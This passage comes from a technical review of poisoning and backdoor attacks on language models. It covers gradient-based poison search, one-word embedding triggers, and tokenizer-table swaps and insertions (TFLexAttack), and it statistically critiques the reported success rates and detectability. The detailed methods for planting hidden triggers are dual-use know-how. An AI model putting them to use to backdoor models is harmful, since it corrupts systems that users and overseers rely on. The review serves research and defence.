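where θ stands for the model's parameters and η is the learning rate. It then measures the attacker's loss at θ′, which is low if the model makes the wanted error on sentences containing the trigger phrase. By the approximation that Garima and colleagues used, this loss falls most when the poison's gradient has a large dot product with the attacker's. The search therefore favours poisons that push the parameters in the direction the attacker wants, wherever those poisons lie in the feature space.

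The search starts with a sentence that contains the phrase and replaces one token at a time until none of the phrase remains. At each position, it tries the 50 tokens that the gradient ranks highest. The attacker does not need the victim's exact weights, because the search averages over several models with different random starting points and amounts of training. Wallace and colleagues measured success only on newly trained models of the same architecture.

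For sentiment classification, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on 67,439 training examples. They tested the phrase "James Bond: No Time to Die" by substituting it for the main noun phrase in 100 negative sentences. With 50 poisons that did not contain the phrase in the training data, the model labelled 49% of these sentences positive. With poisons that contained the phrase, it labelled all of them positive. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8%.

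Generated text was harder to control. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative text after "Apple iPhone". With 150 poisons, people judged nearly 20% of 100 generated samples negative. In a third experiment, they trained a German-to-English translation model from scratch on about 160,000 sentence pairs and tried to make it translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time with up to 150 poisons, some of them repeated copies. For this experiment, they relaxed the rule and let the poisons contain the word "coffee". They tested only 36 sentences, so each one counts for almost three percentage points.

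The sentiment experiment probably trained all of RoBERTa's layers, since the sentence vectors changed after poisoning. If so, it shows that concealed text poison can still work when the whole network is trained, but not that correctly labelled poison can. Two of the published examples are labelled positive, although one calls something "a big fat waste of time" and the other complains of a lack of focus. A search for "James Bond" would miss them, but an annotator who read them would probably object to the label or the broken grammar.

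The language-model experiment had no separate labels that could be wrong, because a generative model learns what to write from the training text itself. Whether poison looks suspicious therefore depends on its content and fluency. One poison in that experiment applied a complaint about the worst phone of 2011 to an invented "George Billboard" instead of the iPhone.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether their sentiment poisons worked by feature collision. Before poisoning, many of the poisons lay farther from the "James Bond" test sentences than ordinary training examples did. After poisoning, some lay close to them. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a two-dimensional plot of 10 poisons and 20 test sentences, but it resembles what Shafahi and colleagues saw when they trained all the layers of an image network. A poison may not need a nearby vector in the original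 model if it changes how the model computes its vectors.

### Correct labels under weaker assumptions

Several later attacks on text classifiers combine correct labels with a more realistic victim, but they use triggers. *Kallima* (2022) assumes that the victim fine-tunes a pre-trained model, and that the attacker has part of the training data but does not know the model's architecture or the training procedure. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) uses a language model to rewrite texts in a particular style, which then serves as the trigger, and reports consistently high success across many styles.

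A trigger makes the attacker's task easier when all the layers can change, because the network can learn to connect the trigger with the label. Every poison and every attacked input share the trigger, much as the image poisons shared a faint copy of the target. Attacks that use triggers therefore provide little evidence about poison that has to work through similarity to one unmodified sentence.

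Even with a trigger, an attack needs more poisons if their labels are correct. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) tested this on SST-2 with a BERT classifier. Fewer than 300 poisons with flipped labels were enough for an ASR of 100%, while a simple clean-label attack needed close to 3,000. The paper's proposed attack needs substantially fewer because it first alters the texts so that a model tends to misclassify them. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* obtains a similar benefit by placing triggers in texts that a model already gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. Both results fit the formula for the logit, in which a poison has more effect when the model assigns a lower probability to its label.

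A brief search found no independent replication of the experiment by Gan and colleagues and no test of their poison on a victim who trains all of BERT. It also found no triggerless attack of this kind from 2025 or 2026 on a generative model. Such work may exist, but for now the evidence for high success rates on text comes from one group's experiments with a frozen model.

### Generative models and larger training sets

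Recent poisoning experiments on large language models mostly use explicit triggers. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), for example, the attacker inserts trigger phrases into 3% of the instruction-tuning examples and changes those examples' labels.

The experiment most similar to the triggerless attack is in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which aims to let a dataset's owner check whether someone has trained a language model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both absent from the training data, and adds poisons that teach the model to connect them. Each poison maximises the cosine of the angle between two gradients, one from training on the poison and one from training directly on the secret prompt and response. Wallace and colleagues' search favours a high value of a similar measure, the dot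 product.

In one test, Bouaziz and colleagues used four secrets, each with a prompt of 256 tokens and a response of one token. They prepared the poisons on one model and then trained another from scratch, with 360 million parameters and different starting weights. Poison made up 0.003% of its training tokens. The test counted a success if the response was among the model's most probable next tokens, for example the top 20 out of 49,136. A model that had never seen the poison would get all four right by chance with a probability of

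(20 / 49,136)⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴,

which is about the level of significance that Bouaziz and colleagues report. The poison must therefore have had an effect, although a token in the top 20 is not necessarily the one the model would write.

Like the target sentence in Gan and colleagues' attack, the secret prompt is fixed before training and absent from the training data. But the prompt is an improbable string of tokens, chosen to avoid interference from ordinary text, and no user would type it by accident. The objective used to craft the poisons also has no term for fluency, and the attacker must know the victim's tokenizer and architecture. The experiment shows that indirect poison can work in pre-training from scratch, which feature collision did not achieve with images. It does not test whether such poison works on a natural sentence that the model already learns to handle from clean data.

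The largest experiments measure how many poisoned documents an attacker needs as training sets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Their poisoned documents contained an explicit trigger followed by random tokens, so that the model would write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

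Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model's output from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough may not apply to triggerless poison. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them probably does little to weaken what the model learns about it. A triggerless attack targets an ordinary sentence, and a larger training set usually contains more similar clean text that counteracts the poison. In the image retests, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept poison at 1% of the data while increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. The success rate of feature collision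 rose from 46% to 78%, but the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%.

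## Experiments that change the tokenizer and leave the weights alone

In data poisoning, the victim trains the model and may do so in a way that ruins the attack. An attacker who has a finished model can change it directly and check the result before publishing it. Huang and colleagues did this by changing the tokenizer. Two years earlier, *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) had changed none of the model's weights except the embedding of a single word.

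### A backdoor in one word's embedding

Yang and colleagues used a rare string such as "cf" or "bb" as the trigger. They changed only the 768 numbers that BERT-Base looks up for that string, about 0.0007% of the model's 110 million parameters. The attacker still has to put the trigger into every text they want the model to misclassify. In the experiments, it appeared about once per 100 words.

They found the new vector by gradient descent. They inserted the trigger into a batch of 32 texts, computed the loss for the attacker's label, and moved only the trigger's vector e against the gradient g:

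e ← e − αg,

where α is the learning rate. After each step they rescaled e to its original length, to make the change harder to notice.

The texts can come from outside the task. In a version they call data-free, Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger into 20,000 samples cut from Wikipedia articles. The vector only has to outweigh the words around it, and one that does so in thousands of unrelated passages will probably do so in a film review too. The table compares this version with an ordinary backdoor that fine-tunes all the parameters on unrelated text. IMDb contains long film reviews, and Amazon product reviews.

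| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no attack (%) | Accuracy, one vector changed (%) | ASR, one vector changed (%) | Accuracy, all parameters changed (%) | ASR, all parameters changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55 | 92.55 | 100 | 62.39 | 81.54 |
| IMDb | 93.58 | 93.57 | 98.61 | 50.08 | 98.90 |
| Amazon | 97.03 | 97.00 | 99.94 | 89.25 | 21.98 |

Fine-tuning all of the model's parameters on unrelated text damages the model, reducing its performance on IMDb to chance. Changing one vector can't affect a text that lacks the trigger, because the model never looks that vector up. The tiny losses on IMDb and Amazon probably occur because a few genuine reviews contain the trigger.

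The length of the training texts matters. Yang and colleagues also learned a vector from SST-2, whose training texts average 10 words, and tried it on Amazon reviews, which average 78. It worked on only 73% of them.

The backdoor also survived further training. After three passes of fine-tuning on clean reviews from the same dataset, the ASR was still 100% on SST-2 and 98.8% on IMDb. This is probably because training mostly changes the vectors of words that occur in the training data, and clean reviews hardly ever contain "cf".

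Yang and colleagues suggest a simple test for anyone who downloads a model. The user inserts each rare word in the vocabulary into a few clean sentences and checks whether any word makes the model give all of those sentences the same label. This works because the trigger word's learned vector dominates any sentence it appears in.

Their attack needs far less training than ordinary fine-tuning, but it isn't training-free. With 20,000 samples in batches of 32, each pass through the data takes 625 gradient descent steps, and the embedding table they update is part of the model's weights. Other researchers define "training-free" differently. In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the term to an attack on tokenizer transplants that optimises a new embedding, because they never fine-tune the networks. In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues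 (2026) use it for an attack that changes only the chat template, the formatting rule that comes with a chat model's tokenizer.

### Exchanging two entries in the vocabulary table

Huang and colleagues presented TFLexAttack (Training-Free Lexical Backdoor Attack) at the Web Conference in 2023. In its simpler form, substitution, the attacker swaps the token ids of two words. In one example, a sentence calls Joe Biden one of the most unpopular presidents in US history. The altered tokenizer gives "unpopular" the id 2759 instead of 19657, and a sentiment classifier then labels the sentence positive. A translation model with the same change produces a Chinese sentence about one of the most popular presidents.

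Swapping two token ids has the same effect on input text as swapping the corresponding rows of the embedding table. Yang and colleagues compute a new row, while Huang and colleagues reuse a row from the model's original training, so they need no gradients.

Reusing a row also limits what the attacker can achieve. If the table swaps "good" and "bad", the model processes "a good film with superb acting" as "a bad film with superb acting", and it may still classify the review as positive because of "superb acting". The vector that Yang and colleagues learned did not have to correspond to any real word, so gradient descent could make it strong enough to outweigh the rest of the sentence.

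Swapping two common words is also less likely to survive fine-tuning than changing "cf". If the victim fine-tunes the model on film reviews with the altered tokenizer, the id that used to mean "bad" will appear wherever a reviewer wrote "good". Most of those reviews are positive, so training would adjust the id's vector to match. Huang and colleagues assume the victim uses the model as it is and report no test with further training.

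### How the attacker picks the partner words

An attacker with several triggers must pair each one with another word and swap their ids. Random pairing might give a positive trigger the id of another positive word. Huang and colleagues therefore first look for candidates around an antonym of the triggers, then match triggers to candidates so that the swapped words are as far apart as possible.

A vocabulary of six words with invented two-dimensional embeddings is enough to show the steps. The triggers are "good" and "great".

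| Word | Embedding | Id before | Id after | What the model now reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (6, 0) | 1 | 4 | awful |
| great | (6, 3) | 2 | 3 | bad |
| bad | (2, 0) | 3 | 2 | great |
| awful | (2, 3) | 4 | 1 | good |
| film | (2, −6) | 5 | 5 | film |
| the | (6, −6) | 6 | 6 | the |

The procedure first averages the trigger vectors, which gives (6, 1.5), and searches for an antonym of the word or idea at that point. Suppose it finds "bad". Two triggers need two candidates, so the procedure adds the nearest neighbour of "bad", which is "awful", at a distance of 3.

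It then measures the distance from every trigger to every candidate:

| | bad | awful |
|---|---|---|
| good | 4 | 5 |
| great | 5 | 4 |

If Q(i, j) is the distance between trigger i and candidate j, and S(i, j) is 1 when the two change places and 0 otherwise, the procedure maximises

the sum of Q(i, j) × S(i, j) over all i and j,

under the condition that every trigger has exactly one partner. Exchanging "good" with "bad" and "great" with "awful" gives a total of 8. The other matching, "good" with "awful" and "great" with "bad", gives 10, so the procedure chooses that one.

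This is a linear sum assignment problem, which Huang and colleagues solve with the standard Jonker-Volgenant algorithm. Their sentiment experiments used only two or three triggers, which allow two or six possible matchings, so an attacker could compare them by hand. The published tables contain no comparison with random partners, so it is unclear how much the procedure improves the attack.

The search for neighbours can return words with the opposite meaning, because such words often appear in the same contexts and their embeddings may be close together. In the toy vocabulary, the next nearest word to "bad" after "awful" is "good", one of the triggers. An attacker with a third trigger would get "good" as the third candidate unless the search excluded it. The printed algorithm searches the whole vocabulary without excluding triggers or other positive words.

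### What happens to the partner word

The toy table also shows that, as a side effect of every exchange, the partner word takes on the trigger's id and therefore its meaning. "The good film" reaches the model as "the awful film", as the attacker wanted, but "the awful film" also reaches it as "the good film". The table has one entry per word, so the exchange applies in every sentence.

Huang and colleagues list as one advantage of their attack that it should, in theory, not affect performance on text without triggers. For substitution, this holds only if the text also contains no partner words. If the partner is rare, few users will notice. But a rare partner may be a poor substitute for "good", since the strongest antonyms tend to be common words.

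The side effect comes from keeping the table one to one. A tokenizer should give each string its own id, but NVIDIA points out that common tokenizer software does not enforce this. A table that gave "good" and "bad" the same id would leave "bad" with its usual meaning, but counting the ids would reveal the duplicate. After an exchange, the table still contains the same words and ids, so the change can be found only by comparing the table with the original file.

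### Adding a word beside the trigger

Substitution removes the trigger from the model's input. This is a problem if the trigger is a politician's name and the attacker wants the translation to insult the politician by name. Insertion, the second form of TFLexAttack, keeps the trigger and adds one or more words next to it.

The attack exploits the way tokenizers break up words. BERT's original table has a single entry for "Obama". The altered table lacks that entry, so the tokenizer builds the name from two fragments, "oba" and "##ma" (the "##" marks a fragment that continues a word). The first fragment carries the id of an added word, such as "good", and the second carries the id that used to belong to the whole name. When the user types "Obama", the model receives "good Obama". The attacker can add a second word by splitting a fragment again, so that the model receives "very good Obama".

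Splitting only works on fragments longer than one character. BERT cuts "U.S." into two letters and two full stops, and Huang and colleagues found no way to insert anything there. "Pfizer" can serve as a trigger because, although its first fragment is the single letter "p", the rest are longer. The spelling also limits how many words can be added. Huang and colleagues left "USDA" out of their insertion experiments because its fragments can't be split enough times to add three words.

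The tokenizer may also use the fragments in other words, which causes another side effect. If "oba" now means "good", any unusual word whose first token is "oba" will add an unwanted "good" to the model's input. The change may also affect the added word. Huang and colleagues describe the fragment and the added word as swapping places in the table, so "good" in ordinary text would no longer have its own id.

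### Sentiment

Huang and colleagues tested both forms on three tasks, with three models for each. They count nine models, but BERT appears under two tasks, so there are eight distinct models. Together they cover the three main methods of building a vocabulary (WordPiece, BPE and UnigramLM). The attack does not depend on the method, because all three produce a table of fragments and ids.

The sentiment experiments used SST-2 and SemEval 2014, a set of reviews in which each label refers to one aspect, such as the food or the service. The triggers for substitution were "good" and "great" on SST-2, and "good", "great" and "excellent" on SemEval.

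| Model | ASR on SST-2 (%) | AUC on SST-2, before and after (%) | ASR on SemEval (%) | AUC on SemEval, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.25 | 90.23, 89.92 | 81.14 | 85.97, 85.35 |
| RoBERTa | 78.13 | 89.21, 88.38 | 82.83 | 91.46, 90.62 |
| XLNet | 84.38 | 91.31, 90.15 | 86.53 | 93.49, 92.83 |

The attack succeeded in 78% to 87% of cases, and AUC fell by an average of 0.74 points. Both results fit the mechanism, since the attack can fail when other words in a review outweigh the exchanged one, and the exchange also affects some ordinary reviews that contain the partner words.

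All 21 success rates that Huang and colleagues report on SST-2, 3 for substitution and 18 for insertion, are multiples of 1/32, so they probably tested about 32 sentences. A set of 64 is also possible, but only if every count happened to be even. With 32 sentences, BERT's 81.25% is 26 successes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 91%. The three models would differ by only one or two sentences, so the table does not show that XLNet is more vulnerable than RoBERTa.

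On SemEval, the substitution rates are consistent with a set of 297 sentences, which reduces each rate's margin of error to 4 to 5 percentage points. The similar results on both datasets make it more likely that the true rate is near 80%.

For insertion, the triggers on SemEval were the nouns "food", "service" and "menu", and the added words were "worse", "worst" and "inferior". The model would therefore receive "the worse food" in place of "the food". On SST-2, the triggers remained "good" and "great". The next table converts the published percentages into sentence counts, assuming 32 test sentences for SST-2 and 199 for SemEval. Each cell lists the successes with one, two and three added words.

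| Model | SST-2, words before the trigger (of 32) | SST-2, words after (of 32) | SemEval, words before (of 199) | SemEval, words after (of 199) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25, 26, 26 | 27, 28, 28 | 144, 150, 146 | 140, 143, 141 |
| RoBERTa | 24, 25, 24 | 26, 27, 27 | 157, 160, 158 | 153, 155, 154 |
| XLNet | 27, 28, 28 | 30, 31, 30 | 167, 171, 168 | 162, 169, 166 |

Huang and colleagues conclude from these results that adding two words works better than adding one or three. They also conclude that the added words work better after the trigger if it is an adjective and before it if it is a noun. They suggest that this second pattern may come from the way these models weigh the position of each word.

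On SST-2, using two words instead of one gains a single sentence in all six comparisons, and position changes the result by two or three sentences. On SemEval, position changes the result by 2 to 7 sentences out of 199. The direction is the same for all three models, which is some evidence for a real pattern, but the models were tested on the same sentences, so the three results are not independent. An attacker could ignore both the number of words and their position without losing much.

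The drop in AUC is clearer. Averaged over both datasets and all three models, it was 1.8 points with one added word, 2.7 with two and 3.4 with three. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fragments, because each added word requires more of them and the tokenizer then uses them in more places in ordinary text. The added words themselves may also contribute. "Worst" is common in negative reviews, and the classifier loses a strong clue when the tokenizer no longer gives that word its usual id.

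### Names of people and organisations

The second task was named entity recognition, in which a model finds names in a text and sorts them into people, organisations, places and others. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could target a film service that recommends titles using names found in users' histories. They tested BERT, GPT-2 and ALBERT on CoNLL-2003, a set of Reuters news articles.

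Substituting other words for "USDA", "Reuters" and "World Cup" succeeded 100% of the time on all three models. Huang and colleagues explain that the tokenizer replaces the name before the model runs, so no model could find it. The 100% success rate therefore confirms that the substitution took place but is little evidence about the models, since a search-and-replace on the input text would achieve the same rate. The models' F1 scores fell by no more than 0.24 points.

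Insertion is a more interesting test because the name stays in the input, so the attack works only if the model misses or misclassifies it. In one of Huang and colleagues' illustrations, a single extra token id before "Joe Biden" makes BERT miss the name but still find "U.S." in the same sentence. In the experiment, the triggers were "Reuters", "Internet" and "Japan", and the researchers chose the three added words at random.

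The success rates ranged from 80% to 92%. For all three models, words before the name did more damage than words after it, and three words did more than one or two. Random words were enough, so the models seem to rely heavily on the words next to a name.

Huang and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy even with several added words, because F1 does not change significantly. Their results support this for one and two words, which lowered F1 by an average of 0.5 and 1.0 points, respectively. Adding a third word raised the average loss to 3.5 points, with a worst case of 4.3. A user who compared the model's F1 with its published score might notice a loss of that size.

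### Translation

The third task was translation from English into German, with 2,999 sentence pairs from news articles and the models BERT2BERT, mBART50 and T5. For substitution, Huang and colleagues replaced the names of Bill and Hillary Clinton. They chose words that gave the altered sentence a low perplexity, rather than antonyms, so that it would still read naturally. A headline about Hillary Clinton's lead over Bernie Sanders became one about the lead of a "Normale Person". The German lost its possessive ending, which a careful reader might notice. For insertion, they placed "Trash" before "Trump".

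Both forms succeeded 100% of the time on all three models. A translation counted as a success if it resembled the original but contained what the attacker wanted. This is easy to achieve because a translation model translates the words it receives.

Huang and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On sentences that contained the names, substitution lowered BLEU by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and insertion lowered it by 2.4 to 5.5. On sentences without triggers, BLEU did not change.

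Such a result is almost guaranteed when the token ids are unchanged, because the model receives the same input and gives the same translation. It is harder to reconcile with a true swap of words. If "Clinton" and "person" had changed places, every ordinary sentence about a person would have become a sentence about Clinton, and nearly 3,000 news sentences surely include a few. In this experiment, Huang and colleagues use "trigger" for the replacement words as well as the names, so a test set "excluding the triggers" may also exclude sentences with the replacement words. If so, the zero shows only that the attack doesn't affect sentences containing none of the swapped words, and the test didn't measure the side effect on ordinary sentences that contain the replacement words.

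Unlike a classifier, a translation model also uses its vocabulary table in reverse, to turn the ids it produces into words. If the same altered table is used in both directions, the effect of swapping two entries can cancel out. For example, when a name enters under another word's id and the model copies that id into its output, the reverse lookup prints the original name. This did not happen in the published example, presumably because the German "Person" has a separate entry from the English "person". Names and numbers, which translators often copy unchanged, would be more likely to come back in their original form.

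### Starting scores that do not match

A model should have one score on a given test set before an attack, but Huang and colleagues often report two, depending on which form of the attack the score accompanies.

| Model and dataset | Measure | Before substitution | Before insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | AUC | 90.23 | 90.23 |
| BERT, SemEval | AUC | 85.97 | 90.13 |
| RoBERTa, SemEval | AUC | 91.46 | 94.35 |
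| BERT, CoNLL-2003 | F1 | 89.05 | 83.90 |
| GPT-2, CoNLL-2003 | F1 | 92.22 | 83.28 |
| mBART50, translation, sentences without triggers | BLEU | 43.19 | 34.31 |

The scores agree on SST-2, where both forms used the same triggers, and differ on the other datasets, where the triggers differed. This suggests that Huang and colleagues removed the sentences containing triggers before measuring, which would leave a different test set for each choice of triggers. That could fully explain the difference on SemEval, because "food" and "service" are so common in restaurant reviews that removing the sentences containing them changes the test set considerably.

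It is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. Few of the 2,999 news sentences can mention the Clintons or Trump, so the two translation sets should be nearly identical, yet mBART50 scores almost 9 BLEU points lower on one of them. GPT-2's F1 on CoNLL-2003 differs by a similar amount. Huang and colleagues may have used different versions of the models or much smaller samples. They measure each loss of AUC, F1 or BLEU against the model's own starting score, so the mismatch doesn't invalidate the losses, but it makes comparing substitution with insertion risky.

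### What the success rates leave out

Huang and colleagues do not report how often the unaltered models made the same errors on the trigger sentences. Yang and colleagues did make this check, and their clean SST-2 model gave the attacker's label to 8.96% of the test sentences that belonged to the other class. At that rate, about 3 of the 32 sentences in the tokenizer experiment would count as successes without any attack, and the exchange would have caused about 23 of 26 successes.

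The correction could be larger for insertion on SemEval, where the attack was meant to make the model label any sentence containing "food", "service" or "menu" as negative. Some reviewers complain about the food, and the clean model would label those reviews negative anyway. If the 199 test sentences include such complaints, they raise the ASR, as did the reviews in the earlier example that already had the attacker's label. The published description doesn't rule this out.

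Other researchers could settle these points by repeating the experiment. Huang and colleagues write that their code is available on GitHub, but a saved copy of the repository they name, *TFLexAttack* by Jinxhy, contains only a notice that the source code is "coming soon".

Song and colleagues tested the method for comparison with their own attack, which uses claims in news stories as triggers. They found that the method had "limited effectiveness", which they attribute to its reliance on single words and to how little an attacker can change by substituting or inserting words through the vocabulary table. This fits the results on sentiment, where "good" and "bad" often decide the label. Whether a news story is false seldom depends on one word, so swapping one has less influence on the classifier's answer.

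Tokenizer manipulation is nevertheless now standard in lists of risks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), for example, includes it among the dangers of downloading models from public hubs, along with malicious model files and compromised adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour).

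## How finely each attack can be aimed

How useful a backdoor is to an attacker depends on which inputs it affects and on what the output can become. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, offer a way to make the choice of inputs precise. The attacker picks a filter function F that is 1 for every input they want to affect and 0 for all others. Two quantities then measure the aim:

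target damage = rise in the error rate on inputs with F(x) = 1,

collateral damage = rise in the error rate on inputs with F(x) = 0.

A perfectly aimed attack has high target damage and no collateral damage. The attack by Gan and colleagues targets a single sentence, so F is 1 only for that sentence. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model targets every input, so F is 1 everywhere. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) places most poisoning research at these two extremes and calls an attack on a defined part of the data more realistic.

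### From one sentence to a group of texts

An attack on one sentence probably affects slightly more than that sentence, because each poisoned example also pushes the target's neighbours towards the new label. This would explain why most of Gan and colleagues' attacks still worked after the target was translated into German and back. They report only overall clean accuracy, so it is unclear how many unrelated sentences near the target also changed label.

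A backdoor with a trigger can be equally narrow. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP*, used a language model to write a continuation of each sentence. They trained a classifier to give the wrong label only when a sentence was followed by its own continuation. On SST-2, this succeeded 93.8% of the time. When a sentence was followed by another sentence's continuation, the classifier still gave the right label 88.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a version not trained on such pairs. The attacker can choose new sentences after training, but must control the training and add text to every sentence they attack.

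Wallace and colleagues aimed more widely, at all sentences containing a phrase such as "James Bond". Jagielski and colleagues aimed more widely still, at groups of similar texts. Their attacker has data similar to the victim's training set, but not the set itself. The attacker trains a model on this data and sorts the texts into 100 clusters by their position in the model's feature space. The attacker then chooses one cluster and adds texts from it to the victim's training data with the wrong label. Unlike Gan and colleagues' poison, these examples would look wrong to an annotator. But the attack works on texts the attacker has never seen, and those texts don't need a trigger.

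Jagielski and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews with 12,500 training examples, adding up to two mislabelled reviews for every genuine one in the targeted cluster. For a cluster of 136 reviews, that is at most about 270 poisoned reviews, or 2% of the training data. When the victim fine-tuned all of BERT, the error rate in the five worst-hit clusters rose by an average of 30 percentage points, and in the worst one by 51. The error rate outside the targeted cluster rose by less than one point. When the victim trained only BERT's last block and the classifier, the average rise in the five worst-hit clusters was 6 points.

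Feature collision in images showed the opposite pattern, probably because its labels were correct. When the labels in a cluster are mostly wrong, a network with all its layers trainable can learn the cluster as an exception.

The figures for the worst-hit clusters overstate what an attacker could expect from a cluster chosen in advance. The average over the ten worst was 21 points, and Jagielski and colleagues tested only a sample of the clusters on BERT. A cluster also may not match any topic the attacker cares about. On photographs of faces, where the researchers could compare the two methods, clusters gave an average target damage of 34 points in the five worst cases, compared with 19 for groups defined by age and race.

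In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested groups defined by subject on CivilComments, a set of internet comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. One group consisted of 314 non-toxic comments annotated "buddhist". In their strongest attack, they flipped two-thirds of the labels in one group and trained four small BERT-family models. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points on average for the smallest groups, but by 48 points for the group of 314 and 79 points for a group of 5,541.

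For mid-sized groups, the effect depended heavily on the model. The group of 314 lost 2 points on BERT Tiny and 82 on BERT Medium. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to larger models' capacity to memorise unusual parts of the data. They also note that an earlier study of simple linear models found no relation between a group's size and how easily it could be poisoned, so there is no general minimum size for a target group.

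The attack on a single sentence succeeded and the attack on a small group did not, but the two experiments placed their poison differently. Gan and colleagues moved about 40 poisons towards one SST-2 sentence. Gupta and colleagues flipped labels on existing comments, so a small group received few poisons. Comments on the same subject may also lie far apart in the feature space. With few and scattered poisons, the model can still classify the group by the rules it learned from the rest of the data.

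| Attack | Inputs it is meant to affect | When the attacker must choose them | Must someone add text to the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | One sentence | Before training | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Any sentence followed by its own continuation | After training | Yes |
| Wallace and colleagues | Sentences containing a phrase | Before training | No |
| Jagielski and colleagues | A cluster of similar texts | Before training | No |
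| Huang and colleagues | Every sentence containing a word | Before publishing the tokenizer | No |

### Why a changed vocabulary entry affects every sentence

Suppose a tokenizer cuts a sentence into the pieces s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. If T is the vocabulary table, the model receives

T(s₁), T(s₂), …, T(sₙ).

A tokenizer gives each piece s an id T(s) that depends only on s. If an attacker changes T(s), the change applies wherever s occurs, regardless of the surrounding text. The filter function can therefore only be "contains s".

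One scenario that Huang and colleagues propose runs into this limit. A German post calls gender-equitable recruitment bad and demands its removal. To show English-speaking moderators a harmless translation, the attacker alters the tokenizer so that it turns "bad" into "good" and puts "not" before "remove". But the same tokenizer would change those words in all other German posts. Complaints about bad weather and bad service would reach the moderators as praise, and the moderators would probably soon notice.

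An attack on a name can affect other uses of the same word. Huang and colleagues replaced "Bill", "Hillary" and "Clinton" as separate words to hide the Clintons from a translation model. This would also affect text about every other person called Bill and every town called Clinton. If the tokenizer ignored capital letters, the attack would even affect the ordinary word "bill".

An attacker might want to change only sentences that mention both a politician's name and a certain policy. A vocabulary table can't encode this condition, but a model can learn it in training. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "composite" backdoor that activates only when several trigger keys all appear in different parts of a prompt. It also describes backdoors that respond to a topic, however the user words it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trained trigger based on the length of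 the input rather than its words.

An attack through a vocabulary table can be aimed more finely if the tokenizer allows tokens to span several words, because the table can then contain an entry for a whole phrase. An entry for "carbon tax" would leave other taxes alone, but it would still apply to praise and criticism of the tax alike, and it would miss "a tax on carbon".

Tokenization also depends partly on neighbouring characters. BERT's "##" fragments match only inside a word, and other tokenizers distinguish capitals or check for a preceding space. An attacker could use these rules to affect a name without affecting the same letters inside a longer word. The rules usually don't depend on anything beyond the edges of the word, so they cannot connect a name with a policy mentioned ten words later.

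A third possibility is to let the model combine two changes. Suppose an attacker alters two words, each of which lowers a review's logit by 1. A review with a logit of 1.5 stays positive if it contains one of the words and becomes negative if it contains both. This works only for reviews whose logit starts between 1 and 2. Reviews with a lower positive logit become negative after one word, and reviews above 2 stay positive even with both. The attacker would get a crude version of the intended condition, with many errors. In translation even this is unlikely to work, because each altered word tends to appear in the output whether or not the other is present.

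The argument also applies only to the vocabulary table. The files that come with a tokenizer can contain other rules for preparing text, and a rule that examines the whole input could check for two words at once. Wang and colleagues, for example, change the chat template, which formats an entire conversation. A reader therefore learns little about how finely an attack can be aimed from the label "tokenizer manipulation."

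### One word in a million reviews

An invented example gives a sense of scale. A company classifies a million reviews, and 5% of them contain a word that an attacker has altered. If the attack succeeds on 81% of these, roughly the rate Huang and colleagues report for BERT, it flips

1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.81 = 40,500 labels.

If every flip goes from positive to negative, the share of positive reviews falls by about 4 percentage points. For a sample of a million reviews, 60% of them positive, the standard error of that share is only 0.05 points. Real opinion also varies for other reasons, but a company that tracks the share over time could notice a 4-point drop on the day it installed a new model.

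The drop would be smaller if some reviews flipped from negative to positive. Suppose the altered word is "good" and 80% of the reviews containing it are positive. The rest may say that a product is "not good", which the model would receive as "not bad". If these flip at the same rate, 32,400 reviews become negative and 8,100 become positive. The net drop is then 2.4 points, although 40,500 labels are still wrong.

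Most of these errors may also be useless to the attacker. If only 2% of the reviews with the altered word concern the product they want to harm, 810 of the flipped labels are intended and the other 39,690 affect other products. Comparing the model's labels with customers' star ratings would reveal thousands of contradictions, all in reviews containing the same word. This check would work even if the company had never used a clean model and had no earlier share to compare.

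Attacks on rare words are harder to detect. If the attacker alters a company's name that occurs in only 100 of the million reviews, 81 labels flip and the overall share moves by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which no one would notice by watching that share. This requires the partner word to be rare too.

A single-sentence attack flips one label in the million, perhaps with a few neighbours. The price of this precision is a new set of poisons for each target, made before training starts. The computing is probably cheap. With 300 base sentences, 60 candidate words and an assumed starting population of 10, the first round of the search requires at most

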